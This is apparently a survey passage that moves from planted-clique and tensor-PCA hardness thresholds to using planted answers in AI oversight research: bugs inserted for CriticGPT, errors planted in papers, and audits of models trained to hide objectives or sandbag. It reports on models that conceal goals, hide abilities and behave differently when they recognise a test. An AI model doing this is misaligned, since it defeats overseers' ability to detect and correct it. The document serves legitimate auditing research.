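For detection, Kunisky, Wein and Bandeira proved that the low-degree advantage at degree D stays bounded when λ is below a constant times n^(p/4)/D^((p−2)/4), which is the formula for the algorithms with D in place of ℓ. Sum-of-squares lower bounds are coarser but consistent with this. If λ is below n^(p/4−ε), sum-of-squares fails even at degrees up to a small power of n.

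Recovery requires a separate bound. Fu and Sohn (2026) proved one with the same dependence on D in *Low-degree estimation thresholds in planted hypergraphs and tensor PCA*. It applies to hidden vectors with independent entries of mean 0, provided that very large entries are rare enough. Below the threshold, every polynomial of degree D has vanishing correlation with the product of any fixed number (two or more) of hidden entries. Earlier work had proved this dependence for odd p when v is uniform on the sphere.

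However, the bound covers only a narrow range of degrees. For p = 3 and Gaussian entries, it holds for D up to about n^(3/35), which is about 10 even at n = 5 × 10^11. Fu and Sohn think this limit probably comes from their proof method. A concurrent result by Tsirkas, Wang and Zadik covers Gaussian entries with D up to nearly √n, but only for signals weaker by a further factor of √D and some logarithmic factors.

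Fu and Sohn found a different kind of transition for sparse tensors. Suppose p = 3 and the maker chooses each index with probability ρ, then raises every entry whose three indices are all chosen by μ. If the chosen set is much larger than √n but still a vanishing fraction of all indices, there is a sharp threshold at

μ = 1/(√e · nρ²).

For n = 10,000 and ρ = 0.1, this threshold is about 0.006 (with symmetric noise). Slightly below it, polynomials of degree up to some small power of n do no better than a constant guess, while slightly above it, a polynomial-time algorithm recovers almost the entire set. The algorithm counts hypergraph versions of trees. Trees work because the hidden entries are all positive and don't have to cancel in pairs. The number of these trees grows only exponentially, which produces the constant e, as in the threshold √(n/e) for planted clique. In planted clique,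 counting denser patterns lowers the threshold further, but here the signal in each entry is too weak for the extra hyperedges to help.

The same paper answers a question that Schramm and Wein left open about recovering a dense subgraph with n^ξ vertices, where ξ is at most 1/2. Low-degree recovery becomes possible when the average degree within the subgraph exceeds d^ξ, up to small powers of n, where d is the average degree in the whole graph. For a 100-vertex subgraph of a graph with 10^8 vertices and average degree 10,000, this threshold is about 10. Schramm and Wein had proved hardness only when the average degree within the subgraph was below about one.

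Statistical query bounds are less informative for tensor PCA. Wein points out that ordinary statistical query algorithms do worse on this problem than the best fast methods, so their failure doesn't show where the problem becomes hard for all fast algorithms.

A hypergraph version of planted clique and planted k-XOR also reduce to tensor PCA. *Average-Case Reductions for k-XOR and Tensor PCA* treats the tensor as a k-XOR instance with a very noisy equation for every set of k variables. If m equations each have advantage δ, the known fast methods for k-XOR need δ²m to be about n^(k/2). A tensor of order k has n^k entries, each with signal λ/n^(k/2), so δ²m is λ² and the condition becomes λ of about n^(k/4). The reductions connect problems at many densities between k-XOR and tensor PCA, so a faster algorithm for one can give faster algorithms for others.

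## Using planted instances as oversight tasks with known answers

Hair and Sahai's receiver knows where the easy part of the public key is because the receiver put it there. Researchers who study the oversight of AI systems plant flaws in tasks for a similar reason. They test whether a human reviewer, a model acting as a judge, or a person working with an AI assistant can find the truth in tasks that they could not have solved alone. To score such a test, the experimenter needs the right answer, and an experimenter who inserted the flaw already has it. If the answer came from a stronger judge instead, someone would have to check that judge.

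*FindTheFlaws* (2025) describes a shortage of material for this research. Many collections contain correct solutions to hard problems, but few contain flawed solutions in which experts have confirmed that there is an error and what it is.

### What a planted task needs

The planted answer should be essentially the only correct one, or a solver can be marked wrong for a correct answer. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) inserts security flaws into code from GitHub and assumes the original code had none. If a model reports a real flaw that was already there, the benchmark counts it as a false alarm.

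Scoring should take little effort and much less skill than solving. Scoring is easy for a planted clique, but for an error planted in a text, someone has to decide whether a reviewer's comment describes that error. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 recent papers and used three language models from different companies to make this decision. The three agreed in 93.5% of 4,084 decisions. Agreement doesn't prove that they were right, but they had a record of each error and only had to match comments to it.

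A solver also shouldn't be able to score well by guessing or taking another shortcut. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) asked 12 language models whether pieces of hardware code met their specifications. Llama 3.3 70B called 74% of the faulty pieces faulty, but it named the real defect in only 41% of them. *EngTrace* (2025) applies a stricter rule to judge models, which it tests on 120 defects planted in engineering solutions. A judge gets credit only if it flags the altered step and does not flag the same step in its original form.

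The planted cases should resemble natural ones, and their difficulty should be adjustable, because a test that every solver passes can't show which is better. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, the errors Litvak (2026) first planted in psychology papers were too easy for current models. Deleting important information, such as how the main measure was calculated, made the errors harder to notice. Zubeldia and colleagues used three levels of severity. Their citation errors, for example, range from a slightly misquoted value to a reversed conclusion.

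Finally, the solver must not have access to the answer. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) points out that a reviewer with internet access can't look up an error that someone has just inserted. Once the test is public, future models may learn the answers in training, but the experimenter can plant new errors in other papers.

### Sizing a planted clique

Planted cliques do well on all of these requirements except resemblance to natural cases. Suppose an experimenter plants a clique of 40 vertices in a random graph with 10,000 vertices. A grader can check a proposed answer with 780 look-ups. A purely random graph of this size contains about 2 × 10^(−123) 40-cliques on average, so the clique could not plausibly have arisen by chance. It is also almost certainly the only one of its size, because fewer than one graph in two million contains an outside vertex adjacent to 39 of its members.

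The instance also looks harder than it probably is. The clique is well below both √n and the 61 vertices that message passing needs on the whole graph, but correctly guessing two seed vertices lowers the second threshold to about 30, as explained earlier, so message passing should then find the clique. Of the graph's roughly 50 million pairs of vertices, 780 lie inside the clique, so a solver needs about 64,000 random guesses on average. If each attempt takes 20 rounds of 2,500² steps on the roughly 2,500 remaining vertices, the whole search takes a little over two hours at a billion steps per second.

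A smaller clique doesn't help much. If it has 25 vertices, the solver can use seeds of three. On average, one in about nine million triangles lies inside the clique, and a correct seed leaves about 1,250 vertices, including the other 22 members, which is just above the threshold of 21. By the same estimate, this search takes about three days. The thresholds are asymptotic, so an experimenter should run the attack before relying on these figures. But an asymptotic gap clearly does not guarantee that instances of a given size are hard.

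Planted cliques in larger graphs can be hard to find, but the graphs are unwieldy. For a clique of 76 among a million vertices, the best running time that Kunisky and Mao give is about 10^25 steps, ignoring constants. The list of edges and non-edges is about 62 gigabytes, far more than a person or a language model can read. New results can also lower the running-time estimate after the experimenter has published the task. Kunisky and Mao's improvement lowered it by a factor of about 60,000.

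### Puzzles for language models

A solver that can't run a program struggles with much smaller instances, which most puzzle benchmarks for language models use. *BeyondBench* (2025) builds logic puzzles from a random hidden assignment and adds clues until no other assignment fits. Its satisfiability formulas have 4 to 12 variables, and a program could try all 4,096 assignments of 12 variables in an instant. *SAT-RL* (2026) trains language models on puzzles that ask for a clique of a given size, a colouring of a graph, or a set of numbers with a given sum. In each case a simple program can check the answer.

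Other benchmarks get their answers from a solver instead. *Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (2026) runs the solver MiniSat on every formula, so it can include unsatisfiable formulas, which planting an assignment can't produce. However, this limits the benchmark to sizes MiniSat can handle. *SATBench* (2025) turns formulas into 2,100 short stories and asks whether all the conditions in a story can hold at once. Random guessing gets half of these right, so the benchmark also grades the reasoning behind correct answers.

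These benchmarks require only that the model doesn't have the answer key, not that a hardness conjecture holds. *Planted-solution SAT and Ising benchmarks from integer factorization* (2026) does rely on a conjecture, because its larger instances are hard only if factoring is. Someone who multiplies two large primes knows the factors of the product, but anyone else has to factor it. The quietly planted formulas of Ahmadi and colleagues also need a conjecture, because their hardness proof covers only statistical query algorithms.

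### Errors inserted into code and papers

OpenAI used planted bugs to train CriticGPT, a model that critiques code. As *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) describes, OpenAI paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a code review, and checked that an existing AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts, although OpenAI didn't strictly enforce this rule. They then rated several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used the ratings to train CriticGPT.

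Two raters often disagreed about which critique of ordinary flawed code was better, but they agreed more often when both had a description of a specific bug. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse, even on naturally occurring errors.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than paid reviewers, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each task. Reviewers who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer nonexistent ones. A separate experiment used competition problems, for which automatic tests identified the correct programs, so no bugs had to be planted. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs was correct, and an AI critic did not significantly improve their choices.

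Later studies planted errors in scientific papers. *FLAWS* (2025) contains 713 pairs, each made up of a paper and an inserted error that invalidates one of the paper's key claims. GPT-5, the best model in that study, identified 39.1% of the errors when allowed to name ten suspicious passages per paper. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, the best systems found 70.6% of the errors in astrophysics papers and 81.1% in machine learning papers.

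Litvak's best system caught 71 of 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and all the systems together caught 93. The other seven were all deletions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the authors had reported all their measures, and no system flagged the omission. The rates in these studies are hard to compare because they depend on both the reviewers and how well the experimenters hid the errors.

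*Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) uses a smaller task, in which a model must tell a sound experiment proposal from a flawed copy. The proposals are taken from published machine learning papers, and each copy has one added methodological flaw, which typically changes only about 2% of the text. The model sees both versions and gets credit only if it picks the sound one in both orders, which random guessing achieves a quarter of the time. The best models scored about 78–79% on 1,858 pairs.

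That score is hard to interpret. Human validators estimated that 86% of the pairs are valid, so even a perfect judge might score well below 100%. Ebadian and colleagues had also removed pairs that a panel of models solved in both orders, so the remaining pairs are harder than average.

All these studies rely only on a hidden answer key. Nobody claims that the inserted errors are computationally hard to find.

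### Hidden objectives for auditors to find

An experimenter can also plant a fault in a model by training it to pursue some objective and hide it. Auditors then try to identify the objective. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) describes one such game from 2025, in which three of four human teams succeeded. But people can't play the same game again once they know the answer.

Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* used AI agents to repeat the game many times, since they can start afresh each time. A single agent solved it in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions and often fixed on an early hypothesis. Pooling the findings of many agents raised the success rate to 42%. Another agent held hundreds of conversations with each of several other test models and uncovered 7 of 10 planted behaviours, although a person had to read through the many suspicious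 conversations it collected.

AuditBench is a set of 56 models in which Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, using two training methods and two ways of training the model not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model and submitted ten guesses about the planted behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat and in 58.0% with a tool that writes many different openings for a text and has the model continue them.

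The way the researchers planted the behaviour mattered about as much. The investigator succeeded in 51.3% of runs, averaged over all the tools, on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviour from documents describing it. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and been trained harder against confessing. Several tools that helped with the easier models made results worse on the harder ones. A tool's score on one kind of planted behaviour is therefore a poor guide to how it would do on a behaviour that arose by accident.

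The answer key is also wrong if the planting didn't work. Sheshadri and colleagues report that every AuditBench model showed its planted behaviour more often than the original model did. But in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026), only 7 of 13 AuditBench models passed a prespecified check that the behaviour was present.

Audits also need some models with nothing to find. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) gave auditors five models. Two hid some of their abilities in tests, and the other three were harmless but had odd behavior that made them look suspicious. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly and flagged all three harmless models. When the auditors could also train the models, they got two right.

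Like the inserted errors, these audits rely on a hidden answer key rather than a conjecture. But in general, finding a fault planted in a neural network can be as hard as detecting a sparse principal component, according to *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022).

### Signs that give the planting away

Carelessly planting a satisfying assignment leaves a bias that a majority vote can detect, and inserted errors can leave clues too. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) found obvious examples in a benchmark whose bugs came from GPT-4. Some variables contained the words "bug introduction", and some comments pointed out where the bug was, so a model could pass such a test without understanding the program.

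Planted objectives leave traces inside the model. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares 33 finetuned test models with their original versions. The method runs both versions on unrelated text and subtracts the original's internal activations from the finetuned model's at the first few words. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the average difference translated into words such as "culinary". An AI auditor with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general topic of the training as one that could only chat with the models. *Diff Mining* (2026) found similar traces by comparing the finetuned and original models' predictions for the next word.

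Mixing ordinary text into the training data removes most of the trace, but sometimes also weakens the planted behaviour. Auditing tools that succeed on models trained without this mixing may be detecting the planting method. A behaviour that emerged gradually in ordinary training might leave no comparable trace.

Experimenters can test for such signs before they use the material. Ebadian and colleagues rejected pairs in which unnatural wording revealed the altered version. McAleese and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish altered code from the original; small models did poorly and larger ones did better. But a successful classifier doesn't prove that the alterations left a sign, because it may be detecting the bugs themselves.

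### Comparing planted and natural errors

Even without such signs, planted errors may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. Mahmud compared the two on the same 42 hardware designs. The natural errors came from language models' attempts to write the code, and each planted error changed a single operation in correct code. The 12 reviewers missed natural errors in 28 of 504 reviews and planted errors in 9 of 504. Testing with planted errors therefore understated the miss rate for natural errors by a factor of about three. The reviewers rejected correct code 21–22% of the time in both tests, because the correct code was the same.

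Natural errors also need a reliable answer key. Mahmud's key came from simulations, and in six of the original 120 pairs the code labeled faulty was correct but failed for technical reasons. These six pairs accounted for half the misses, so Mahmud removed them.

Kumar, Bararia and Raj (2026), in *Bigger Isn't Always Better*, report a much larger difference. Their score, from 0 to 1, combines the share of bugs a model finds with the share of its reports that are correct. The best model scored 0.847 on planted bugs and 0.066 on real ones. But the median code change was 117 lines long for real bugs and 5 for planted ones. A program had also inferred the real bugs' locations from the lines developers later changed. The drop therefore combines the effects of longer code, a less certain answer key and the use of real bugs instead of planted ones.

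At OpenAI, by contrast, reviewers found the inserted bugs harder to catch than the natural ones. How the bugs were selected may explain this, since contractors favoured inserted bugs that an AI critic had missed, while a person had already caught every natural bug in the comparison. CriticGPT also learned to leave out kinds of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Even so, its training carried over to natural errors, where raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

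Choosing planted errors that resemble natural ones can narrow the difference between the two. *RXSynth* (2026) does this for bugs in Java programs. It cites earlier work in which a smaller set of synthetic bugs, selected for their similarity to real ones, made better training data than a larger unselected set.

### Recognised tests and unknown errors

A model may also recognise that it is being tested. Taylor and colleagues note that current models can behave differently during evaluations. A reviewer that suspects a planted error might look harder than it would in ordinary work, and a model that would otherwise misbehave might behave better. Clean copies and harmless decoys help, because the solver can't assume that there is something to find. Zubeldia and colleagues also spread the errors for each paper over three copies, so that no copy had more than four errors. These measures don't help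 if the material looks artificial in some other way.

Planting errors shows which of them a reviewer missed, but not what else is wrong with the work or whether the reviewer's other comments are correct. Litvak's best system made 512 comments and caught 71 planted errors, and nobody checked whether the remaining comments were right.

Zubeldia and colleagues measured false alarms on unaltered copies of the papers and found a rate below 10% for most systems. But an unaltered paper can contain genuine errors, so they had to judge each criticism separately, using computer algebra, short programs and panels of other models. Measuring false alarms therefore requires a reliable judge, which planting was supposed to make unnecessary. Mahmud could mostly avoid this problem because simulations had confirmed the correct version of each design.

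Litvak suggests using the results on planted errors to estimate how many natural errors a paper contains. If reviewers catch 10% of the planted errors of some type, each natural error of that type they find would count as ten. The estimate is accurate only if natural and planted errors of the same type are equally easy to find. The method also cannot estimate the number of errors of a type that no reviewer catches.
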